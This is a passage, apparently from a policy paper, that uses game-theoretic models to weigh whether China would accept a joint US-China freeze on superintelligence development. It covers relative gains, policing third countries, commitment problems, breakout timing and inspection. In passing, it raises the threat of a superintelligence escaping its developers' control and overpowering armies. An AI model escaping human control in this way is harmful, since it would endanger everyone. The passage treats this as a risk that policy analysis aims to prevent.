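Lieshout gave an example that resembles the strongest case for a freeze. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more than it does from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction. Proponents of a freeze think uncontrolled AI is such an enemy.

In Grieco's equation, avoiding a shared catastrophe adds the same amount to both countries' gains and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If avoiding it is worth another 12 to each, China gains 18 and the United States 22. China then accepts if k, the weight it puts on the gap, is below 4.5, up from 1.5. A bigger danger raises the limit further, but China would still refuse if k were high enough. The shared danger therefore does not automatically outweigh the gap, though Katzke and Futerman try to show that in practice it would.

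Some critics start from the same assumptions as the Americans who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that saw itself losing might attack data centres before the project was finished. The developer might lose control of a system able to defeat every army, including its own. And whoever controlled the system could seize power at home.

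From this they conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and would race only if it expected the other to race. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 for each country and a race a value of 1 for each. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for the game they describe.)

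With these payoffs, China needs very little trust in the United States to prefer restraint. If p is the chance that the United States holds back, restraint is worth 10p to China and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p exceeds 1/9. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and little enforcement would be needed.

Their payoffs leave out concern about relative position, which Grieco's k can add. A country that races alone then benefits from its lead as well as its payoff of 2, and the country left behind is worse off because of the gap. The third column also assumes an unequal freeze, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to the United States and only 6 to China.

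| China's k | Trust China needs if the freeze is equal | Trust China needs if it gets 6 and the US gets 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | No level is enough |
| 3 | 78% | No level is enough |

With an equal freeze, the trust dilemma lasts until k reaches 4, which fits Snidal's point that relative gains do less harm when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. With an unequal freeze, the dilemma disappears once k passes two-thirds. This limit is lower than the earlier 1.5 because China is now comparing the freeze with racing ahead while the United States stands still, rather than with having no deal. If the deal is unequal and China is sensitive to relative gains, a problem of trust could turn back into a race, even if both governments believed in the danger.

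### Why a rational state might still race

Katzke and Futerman recognize that a state can fear extinction and still race. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether China loses control of it or comes to dominate. A government that cares only about national survival would build, because 10% is the lower risk. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, had argued that realism contradicts itself if states ignore threats to all humanity, since no nation would survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may believe that removing such a threat would expose it to a more likely one.

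The example gives a different result for the country that is behind. Suppose China expects the Americans to build superintelligence first with a probability of 80% if it holds back alone and 65% if it races. If China wins the race, it has the same 10% chance of losing control. Racing then carries a 65% chance of American superintelligence plus a 3.5% chance of a Chinese accident, for a total of 68.5%, which is only a little better than 80%. China would prefer a freeze to racing as long as the chance of a secret American success under the freeze was below 68.5%. In the original example, the United States would need the chance of a secret Chinese success to be below 10%.

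These probabilities are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A country that is likely to lose a race gives up less by not running it, so China's fear of American dominance is a reason to avoid a race as well as a reason to avoid lock-in. This could make Beijing more willing than Washington to accept a freeze, provided it believes superintelligence is near and would be decisive.

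The paper suggests other options for a trailing power. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to protect from spies. If so, China could keep pace by stealing models and would need a treaty less. If American security prevented that, they expect a threatened rival to consider sabotage or a limited attack. They cite a war game in which the runners-up in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. China would ask for better terms if it trusted its spies than if its only alternative were military force.

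Their third danger applies less directly to China because they describe it mainly as a threat to American democracy. China is not a democracy, but Communist Party leaders might still fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence could push them aside.

The argument's biggest limit is that it covers only superintelligence. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research on why arms control is rare. It is easiest to solve when a technology has not spread through the economy and its military version looks different from the civilian one. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. They think AI in general meets neither, so arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues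 falls between these two cases. Its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations applies only to large training runs, but dozens of existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied the same tension in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), with a model in which the danger depends on how hostile the competitors are. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance of a safe outcome equals the care that team took. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

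Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes care s, the follower must cut its own care to just below s − 0.2 to overtake. With enmity e, the follower would get s(1 − e) by letting the leader win, so it does better by overtaking whenever s is above 0.2/e. The leader can therefore take no more care than 0.2/e without being overtaken. At full enmity (e = 1), it takes 0.2, and disaster is 80% likely. At e = 0.5, it takes 0.4, and disaster is 60% likely. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely careful.

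A smaller lead makes disaster more likely. At e = 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. The danger that a freeze is supposed to remove would therefore grow as China catches up, and a freeze would be worth most to both countries when the race is close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams which know more about each other's skill can take more risks, so openness alone may not calm a race.

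### How large a cut in risk would be enough

China can weigh the relative loss from a freeze directly against the shared danger. Suppose catching up with the United States would be worth 30 to China, it has a 40% chance of catching up without a deal, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. A freeze then takes away a prospect worth 0.4 × 30 = 12, so China comes out ahead only if the freeze reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 12 percentage points.

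| Chance of catching up | Value of catching up | Cost of catastrophe | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 100 | More than 12 points |
| 20% | 30 | 100 | More than 6 points |
| 40% | 30 | 300 | More than 4 points |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | More than 40 points |

A cut of 12 points is a large reduction for a freeze to achieve. If the whole risk were the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider reason enough to stop, even a perfect freeze would remove only 10 points, and China would still refuse on the numbers in the first row. Their case holds only if the catastrophe is much worse than 100 on this scale. That is a fair assumption if the catastrophe is human extinction, because it is hard to see why extinction would be only about three times as bad as coming second.

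The calculation also leaves out the chance that China falls further behind without a deal. If that chance is 25% and the loss would be 40, a freeze spares China an expected loss of 10. Its net loss from a freeze then falls from 12 to 2, and the cut in catastrophe risk it would need in return falls from 12 percentage points to 2. By this measure, the fear of a growing American lead gives China as much reason to accept a freeze as a 10-point cut in the risk of catastrophe would.

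People disagree about nearly every number here. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is and say that experts disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control. It is also unclear how much of the risk a freeze would remove. A freeze that only postponed a catastrophe by two years would deserve little credit. China's chance of catching up depends on its chip factories and on how long American improvements remain easy to copy.

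Lieshout assumed, as many theorists do, that states value a distant payoff less than a near one. If Beijing discounted the future by 5% a year, a catastrophe ten years away would weigh about 61% as much as one today, and the 12 points would become almost 20 if the benefits of catching up came at once. He also noted that states tend to take risks to avoid losses but avoid risks when pursuing gains. A leadership that regarded second place as a loss might prefer the gamble of a race even if a freeze had the better average outcome.

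The value China puts on catching up makes the biggest difference in the table, and it may be the hardest number to estimate. Chinese leaders have lived with a much larger American nuclear arsenal for decades. If they think they could also live with a lasting American lead in AI, 30 may be too high. If they think such a lead would let Washington bring down the Communist Party, catching up could be worth almost as much to them as avoiding a catastrophe, and a freeze would have to remove 40 points of risk for them to favor it.

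## What policing other countries adds to the calculation

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that two countries impose a freeze only on themselves. Under the MIRI draft, China would also have to stop everyone else. This could make the deal more or less attractive to Beijing, depending mainly on which countries needed stopping.

### The countries behind China

A country in second place can lose its rank to those below it. If China and the United States stopped and everyone else kept their present pace, the lags estimated by Scher and colleagues imply that the next country would catch up with China after about eighteen months and with the United States after two years. China would lose its place first, so it has its own reason to want the freeze enforced on other countries. The Soviet Union had a similar motive when it worked with Washington against the spread of nuclear weapons. It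 worried about West Germany, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti stressed in a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

Eighteen months is probably too short, because many developers elsewhere build on models the leaders publish. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and only 14.9% on Korean ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). If the leaders stopped releasing better models, developers like these would have to do much more of the work themselves.

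Few countries are close to the frontier now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only two places where companies develop frontier models. In a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 24 of the 25 best open models were Chinese, and the other came from the French company Mistral. That ranking leaves out closed models. Downloads were also concentrated in China and the United States, which had 44.2% and 27.9% in the 2025 figures in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, compared with 2.7% for Britain and 2.4% for Germany.

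France, South Korea, Britain and Germany are all American allies. If they are the countries most likely to overtake China during a freeze, policing them protects China's rank without alienating any of its close partners.

The MIRI draft would also give China a veto equal to America's on a two-member Executive Council, although China is behind in both models and chips. That is more authority than China could expect from its technical position alone, and Washington could not take it away without breaking the agreement.

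Policing would also reduce the danger to China from other countries' AI. A superintelligence that escaped control in a French or Indian laboratory would threaten China as much as an American one. The American and Chinese governments have already discussed a smaller version of this problem. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said they would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

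This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared interest in policing others, but it covers hackers and terrorists, and it fits badly with the open-weight models that Chinese companies regularly release. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States might therefore want to police China's own exported models first.

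### A freeze with a third state in it

Adding a third state to the earlier example changes China's answer. In a bilateral freeze, China gains 6, the United States gains 10, and Beijing gives the gap a weight, k, of 2, so China values the freeze at −2 and refuses.

Suppose a third state is close behind China, and Beijing considers it as important a rival as the United States. China then compares its own gain with the average gain of these two rivals. If the freeze does not bind the third state, that state gains 10, because the world becomes safer and it catches up while the others stand still. If the United States and China force it to stop too, its gain falls to 0, because the progress it gives up cancels out the added safety. Policing it reduces their combined gains by 4, normally split equally between them.

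| Version of the freeze | US gain | China's gain | Third state's gain | Value to China (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds only the two powers | 10 | 6 | 10 | –2 |
| Binds a rival, both powers police it | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Binds a rival, the US polices it alone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Binds China's partner, both powers police it | 8 | 4 | 0 | –4 |
| Same, but pressing the partner costs China 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | –10 |

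China refuses the bilateral freeze but accepts the one that also binds its rival, even though it gains less that way (4 instead of 6). Under the second freeze, China gains as much as its rivals do on average, so the gap is zero.

The result reverses when the third state is China's partner. China doesn't mind a partner growing stronger, so it gains nothing from holding that state back and compares itself only with the United States. With the same gains and the same policing burden, China now values the deal at 4 − 2 × 4 = −4. If coercing a friend is a greater burden than coercing a rival, as it presumably is, the deal is worth even less to China.

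China might prefer to leave its partner out of the freeze. A partner that kept developing AI and shared the results could raise China's gain to 10 and cut America's to 4. With k still at 2, the United States would value that deal at 4 − 2 × 6 = −8 and refuse it. The United States would therefore have to insist that China police its partners, which is the part of the deal China would like least.

Snidal argues that the more competitors there are, the less the comparison between any two of them matters. A fast-rising rival therefore gives both powers a reason to overlook the gap between them, provided the deal stops that rival. But if policing succeeds and the rival drops out of contention, each power will compare itself mainly with the other.

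The example exaggerates the third state's importance. At k = 2, China accepts the second version only if the third state makes up more than a quarter of the comparison. If China weights its rivals by computing power, as before, all the third parties together make up only about a fifth, and the value to China is −0.8, so it narrowly refuses. If policing made the freeze last longer and the extra safety were worth 2 more to everyone, the value would rise to 1.2 and China would accept. Protecting its rank from today's third parties is probably not enough to persuade China, but it may be enough if the government also fears what those countries might build.

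### Pressing China's own partners

In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 28 other countries. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Brazil, Russia and ten African countries, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, among the founders, but no major Western democracy. WAICO's declared purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

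Xi Jinping presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, along with cooperation centres for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He also objected to governments defining national security too broadly, which The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* interpreted as a criticism of American export controls. If China helped enforce a freeze, it would be applying export controls of its own to some of these developing countries.

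A council of two would be even harder to explain. At the WAICO launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Two months later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but still wanted the UN to have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In an Indian analysis, *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) warned that other countries could end up living inside systems built on decisions they had no part in.

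Open-weight models are the most practical thing China offers these countries. Clubic's French report *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* explains their appeal in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America. Closed American models require a credit card, a subscription and a connection to US servers, and American export rules cut some countries off entirely. DeepSeek's models are free and run on modest hardware. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Washington put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which must have helped China promote its own.

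These models are widely used, though estimates vary with what is counted. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on its site in the past year, ahead of American ones. The Stanford analysis put their share at only 17.1% for the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone passed 3 billion downloads in six months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Downloads are a rough measure of influence, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, but the Korean figures show that developers are building on the models.

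A freeze would not destroy this influence at once. Users could keep the models they have, and most adaptation would probably stay far below the MIRI draft's limit on computing power for further training. A Kenyan hospital could keep using a version of Qwen for years, and Qwen might remain among the best free models. But China would have no stronger models to give away. It has officially promised to close the "intelligence gap" for poorer countries, as Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put it, and a freeze would hold that gap where it was.

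Most WAICO members are users of AI, and they care about healthcare, farming and models that work in their own languages. The MIRI draft permits specialised AI for such purposes, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join security and access to computing power for permitted uses. Many governments might accept that trade, and their bigger complaint would be that Washington and Beijing had decided it for them. China could soften this complaint by bringing several developing countries onto the council, which the draft allows if both powers agree, but doing so would reduce the weight of China's own seat.

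Governments that resented Chinese pressure would have fewer ways than usual to punish China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on "swing states" in AI, gives a third state three broad choices: align with the United States, join a bloc centred on China, or stay non-aligned. Normally, a country that China pressures can turn to Washington. If both powers are refusing it chips for the same reason, turning to Washington won't help, so China loses less by applying pressure. This protection disappears if Beijing suspects that Washington will quietly exempt its own friends.

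### Letting Washington do the work

In the example, China does best by far when the United States polices the rival alone. China keeps the freeze, its rival stops, and the United States pays for the enforcement and takes the blame for it. China might reasonably hope for this in practice, because Washington already has the means to stop most of the countries near the frontier. France and South Korea, for instance, depend heavily on chips from American companies and their allied suppliers.

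The United States has less leverage over countries that rely on China. Without Beijing's help, it can't stop a state from training on Huawei chips or hiring Chinese engineers. Huawei makes too few chips to supply many foreign projects now, but that could change during a freeze lasting decades, especially if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Washington would therefore want China's help mainly with China's own partners, where helping would hurt Beijing most and do least for its rank. The obvious bargain is for the United States to press France or South Korea only if China presses its own partners.

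The burden of policing also depends on how many countries need coercing. Coe and Vaynman, writing about nuclear weapons in 2015, argued that the superpowers had to collude to force some states to comply, but could do so only because most states complied willingly. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argued that superpowers can design an optimal mix of threats and bribes. If chips for permitted uses persuaded nearly all of WAICO's members to sign, China might have to threaten only one or two.

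Russia, a founder of WAICO, could easily be one of them. Because it has nuclear weapons, neither power could safely use force against it, and after years of American sanctions, a few more might not achieve much. China could put more pressure on it through trade. But no Russian model was among the 25 best open models in the Stanford analysis, so Beijing would be risking one of its most important partnerships to stop a country that is not yet close to overtaking it.

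## Why promises made during a freeze may not be believed

If Beijing put no weight on relative gains (k = 0), the freeze that gave China 6 and the United States 10 would be worth 6 to China. Beijing might still refuse it, because much of that 6 would arrive over many years, as continued American restraint or regular payments in chips. If Washington could later do better by stopping, and nobody could make it continue, China should not count on the full 6 when it signs.

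Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon (1995) gave the idea its best-known form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would always leave both sides better off. He answered that states hide their strength and resolve from each other, and that a state may be unable to bind itself to the settlement.

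In Fearon's argument, both sides understand each other's motives. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A declining state in this position fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

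*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it. A freeze would stop the race to build superintelligence, but it would depend on promises that one side might later want to break.

### How a deal both sides want can fail

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) expresses the problem as a single inequality. Two players share a stream of benefits worth 1 each year. They value next year's benefits at δ times this year's, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today, or 20 if δ = 0.95. In any year t, either player can stop bargaining and use its power to lock in a share for good, worth M₁(t) to player 1 or M₂(t) to player 2. Using power wastes part of the stream, so M₁(t) and M₂(t) add up to less than B.

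Player 1 expects to be stronger next year, when it could lock in M₁(t+1). Player 2 is at its strongest now and will keep bargaining only if that gives it at least M₂(t). Player 1 can hand over this year's entire benefit, which is 1. It cannot credibly promise to live on less than M₁(t+1) from next year, because by then it could simply take that much. Its best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If this is less than M₂(t), player 2 uses its power now. Since 1 + δB equals B, the condition for failure can be rearranged:

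δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Bargaining fails when player 1's position improves in one year by more than the two players save by not using force.

In an AI freeze, using power would mean leaving the deal and racing. It is reasonable to apply the inequality to this case because Powell also applies it to coups, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses one model for both wars and arms races.

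Player 1 is the side whose bargaining position would improve after signing. That is the United States, even though it is already ahead. China's position is probably strongest before it signs, when it can still race, keep inspectors out and supply other countries with models. After signing, it would have stopped its own projects while the American stock of chips kept growing.

Suppose the AI race is for a prize worth 20, and racing today would destroy a fifth of it and give the United States a 60% chance of winning the rest and China a 40% chance. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to the United States and 6.4 to China, and a freeze saves the remaining 4. The table shows what Washington could credibly offer China if a year of freeze improved the United States' chances in a later race.

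| US chance of winning a race a year later | Best believable offer to China | Offer if Washington later gives only what it must | What China needs to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 8.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

The second column uses Powell's limit, under which Washington keeps only what it could have won by racing and gives China everything else. The deal then fails once the American chance of winning the race passes about 89%. The third column is harsher because it assumes that, from next year, Washington leaves China only what a race would then be worth to China. Under that assumption the deal fails at about 64%, so a rise of five percentage points in the American chance would be enough to break it.

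Fearon's original model is closer to the harsher version, because his rising state makes all the demands. In his notation, state B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of victory now, p₂ its chance from next year on, and c_B the cost of war to the declining state. If war cost China the equivalent of two years of the whole benefit, the limit would again be about 64%. The two models also treat that cost differently. Fearon's states pay it once, so for very patient states almost any shift in power is enough to cause a war. Powell's war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, called d, and for very patient states the power shift Δ must then satisfy Δ(1 − d) > d. With a fifth destroyed, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points.

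A commitment problem requires a large shift in power if the stronger side will share generously later, but a small shift is enough if it will not. Both cases assume that China does not care how much the United States gets.

### The leading power's promise not to break out

Breakout means leaving a freeze, openly or secretly, and resuming development at full speed. The American lead at that moment and the time each country needed to restart would both matter.

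On the index used earlier, the best American model scores 160 and the best Chinese one 152. Suppose American companies need three months to restart and Chinese ones nine, and that both then gain 14 points a year. I chose these restart times to show the mechanism, not as estimates.

The United States could plausibly resume training faster, because its data centres would still be running existing models and could switch over. Beijing might shorten its own delay by ordering companies to pool their chips and staff.

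| Who breaks out | When the other side notices | Who gets a head start | American lead once both are running |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At once | US, 6 months | 15 points |
| United States | After 3 months | US, 9 months | 18.5 points |
| United States | After 12 months | US, 18 months | 29 points |
| China | At once | US, 6 months | 15 points |
| China | After 3 months | US, 3 months | 11.5 points |
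| China | After 12 months | China, 6 months | 1 point |

If China broke out of the freeze and the Americans noticed within three months, China would end up further behind than when it started. It would need almost thirteen months of secrecy to catch up. If the United States broke out, its lead would nearly double even if China noticed on the first day. Better inspection therefore protects the United States more than it protects China, whose main weakness in this example is its slow restart.

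To apply Powell's inequality, suppose each extra point of lead adds two percentage points to the American chance of winning. A breakout that China noticed at once would raise that chance from 60% to 74%, and China could sign only if it expected Washington to share generously later. If a breakout could stay hidden for seven months, the chance would reach about 90%, and even the most generous believable offer would be too small to get China to sign.

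China could shorten its restart by keeping engineers and chips on standby, but it would have to pay for them every year, and Washington might mistake them for preparations to cheat. Powell describes a related problem, in which a state goes to war because it expects to lose less by trying to remove a threat now than by spending indefinitely to deter an attack. If a freeze lasted decades, the yearly expense would add up and make keeping the freeze less attractive compared with ending it.

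Domestic politics could also weaken the American promise. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction takes its country to war because winning would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. A president who expected an AI breakthrough to help win an election might break the freeze for the same reason.

### The leading power's promise to keep paying

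Washington would want China's help most at the beginning, when other countries still had to be brought into the freeze. China would also bear most of the burden then, because it would have to pressure its own partners. If the United States paid for this help in yearly instalments, its reason to pay would weaken as enforcement succeeded.

Suppose the United States promises China 3 a year for ten years, or 30 in total. Policing costs China 15, all of it in the first two years, after which every third party has joined. From then on, China's help is worth only 1 a year to the United States, so China can't count on being paid more than that. Ignoring discounting, it can count on 3 in each of the first two years and 1 in each of the other eight, or 14 in total. Because this is less than the 15 it would spend, China refuses a deal that would leave it 15 better off if the United States kept its word.

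The result changes if the third parties would restart their projects whenever China relaxed its pressure. China's help might then still be worth 4 a year, and Washington would have good reason to go on paying 3. If Washington stopped paying, China could also resume selling chips to its partners or publishing stronger open-weight models. Washington's promise is weakest when China can't undo its contribution, for example if a partner has dismantled its chip factories and blames Beijing.

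Later American governments might also not keep the promise. One of Powell's examples of a failure to commit is that one Congress cannot bind another. Paying China in advance would avoid this, but Beijing could then take the payment and stop enforcing the freeze. Designing payments that neither side can take back is a separate problem.

### The trailing power's promise not to catch up in secret

Washington would also doubt China's promises. If the Chinese government feared an American breakout, it would have a motive to cheat first, and because China starts behind, it would gain more than the United States from a secret success.

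Coe and Vaynman identified a trade-off in which inspectors must see enough but not too much. They call the lower limit the transparency requirement and the upper limit the security requirement. Inspection exceeds the upper limit when the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The amount of inspection needed depends heavily on how fast cheating could succeed. In the earlier example, racing is worth 6.4 to China, and cooperation can add at most 4. Suppose a secret success would be worth 18.4, and running a secret project lowers China's payoff by 0.02 a month. If the project has a 1% chance of succeeding each month, a monthly detection rate of about 1.5% is enough to deter it. If its chance of success is 10% a month, the detection rate must be about 22%.

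Cheating is harder to detect with AI because the same chips serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Coe and Vaynman note that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons for this reason. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe call this a dilemma for cooperation, since states want to restrain military technology without losing valuable civilian uses.

Detection also deters violations only if punishment follows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically hesitates to act on violations and sticks to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Beijing expected punishment for only half of its detected violations, the 22% in the example would become 43%.

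More inspection could make promises easier to believe, but it can also threaten the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to reassure other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003.

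Beijing could have a similar fear about the MIRI draft. American inspectors would know where China's chips were, which would help in an attack, and they might learn which companies or ministries depended on each site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for governments that control the press and keep a lot secret, especially if the inspected sites are military. China's government does both, although inspections at commercial data centres would reveal less than inspections at military bases.

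They also find that if inspection revealed only cheating and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would see a violation immediately and respond just as it would have without a deal. But in a freeze, the honest side has stopped its own work. In the example, China noticed the American breakout at once and still lost six months that it would not have lost in a continuing race. So even perfect inspection would not solve this part of China's problem.

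Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection anyway. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk and agree to intensive verification. A change of leadership in Washington or Beijing might therefore make a freeze easier to agree on, even if the technology had not changed.

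### When the thing being traded is a source of power

Some concessions also change the next negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states dividing territory. The division they agree on this year determines their chances in a war next year, so a state that gives up land becomes less able to resist the next demand.

He found that this need not lead to war. If power changes smoothly as territory changes hands, the stronger state takes a little at a time, never enough to make fighting worthwhile for the other side. In his simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the stronger state can take c(1 − δ)² more each year, where c is the other side's cost of war. With c = 2 and δ = 0.95, it takes half a percent of the territory a year, so if it starts with half, it needs about a century to take everything.

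The outcome depends on how strongly resources affect power. If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning, the side that starts weaker is eliminated or nearly so. If the effect is small, the two states settle into a stable balance. Computing power might resemble either case. If more chips lead to automated research and much better models, small American gains in chips would keep weakening China's position. The freeze could then last for decades while its terms grew worse for Beijing.

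In Fearon's model, war becomes possible if one concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. He gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. Powell showed that if war destroys a share d of everything at stake, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points if a fifth would be destroyed.

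For China, the equivalent of the Finnish islands might be dispersing a research team that it could not easily rebuild. For the United States, it might be a shipment of chips large enough to let China train a model it otherwise could not. Chips could also make American promises more believable, because once China had them, Washington would have less power to exploit China later. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of its new strength, and that European powers did something similar when they let rivals take territory as compensation.

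### Reasons the promises might hold

Power might shift too slowly for any of this to matter. If the American chance of winning rose by three percentage points a year, from 60% to 90% over a decade, the freeze would survive each year even if Washington always gave China only the minimum needed to keep it in the deal. That minimum would be high early on, at about 78% of the first year's benefits, compared with 32% if power were not shifting. After ten years China would still be in a much weaker position, but it would have been compensated along the way.

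This objection holds only if power changes little before the two countries can renegotiate. A freeze that stopped chip production as well as training would help, and so would a ban on research that might suddenly make old chips far more useful. Work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, which Coe and Vaynman summarise, offers another reason for optimism. If one state can see the other choosing to build up its strength, it can deter the attempt by threatening to respond. Such threats help less against a breakout that is quick and easy to hide.

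Another possibility is that a lead in AI would not be decisive. If the United States could not disarm China or threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, even a successful breakout might raise America's chance of getting its way by only a few percentage points. But the lead would have to be indecisive in bargaining as well as in war. Fearon points out that Iraq would not have invaded the United States after conquering Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Washington was worried about the leverage Iraq would have gained over the oil supply. Similarly, an AI lead that could not win a war might still let the United States win disputes over trade or Taiwan.

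A more dangerous race makes the freeze easier to sustain, but mainly if Washington shares the value saved by not racing. If racing would destroy half of the total value instead of a fifth, no shift in power could make Powell's most generous deal fail, because there would be so much more to share. But nothing would force Washington to be that generous. If Washington gave China only what it had to, the deal would still fail once America's chance of winning passed about 68%, barely higher than before.

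Repeated dealings can also make promises believable. If the two countries expect to cooperate for decades, each can threaten to end the cooperation if the other cheats. Fearon illustrates the limit of this threat with two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat doesn't work between them because the first betrayal kills the person who would carry it out. In Powell's version, bargaining fails when striking first instead of second improves a state's chances of winning by more than 25 percentage points, again assuming that fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. In the breakout example, the advantage exceeds 25 points if cheating stays hidden for more than about five months.

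Whether China would have time to respond if the United States broke the freeze depends on how far current models are from a decisive one. Suppose a decisive model would score 200. An American project restarting from 160 would need almost three years to reach that score, and if China noticed at once, it would have more than two years of its own work in which to respond. If 170 were enough, the American project would get there in about nine months, and China would have been working again for less than three months.

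Repeated dealings also make the first negotiation harder. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements become easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms at the start. A freeze meant to last decades would fix its terms for decades, so China might delay signing for years to get better ones while the race went on.

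## What Chinese and American leaders have said about slowing down

No government has offered China a joint freeze, so China has not officially responded to one. The closest evidence is from September 2026, when the head of an American AI company proposed slowing down and China's ministries, newspapers and scholars replied within days.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

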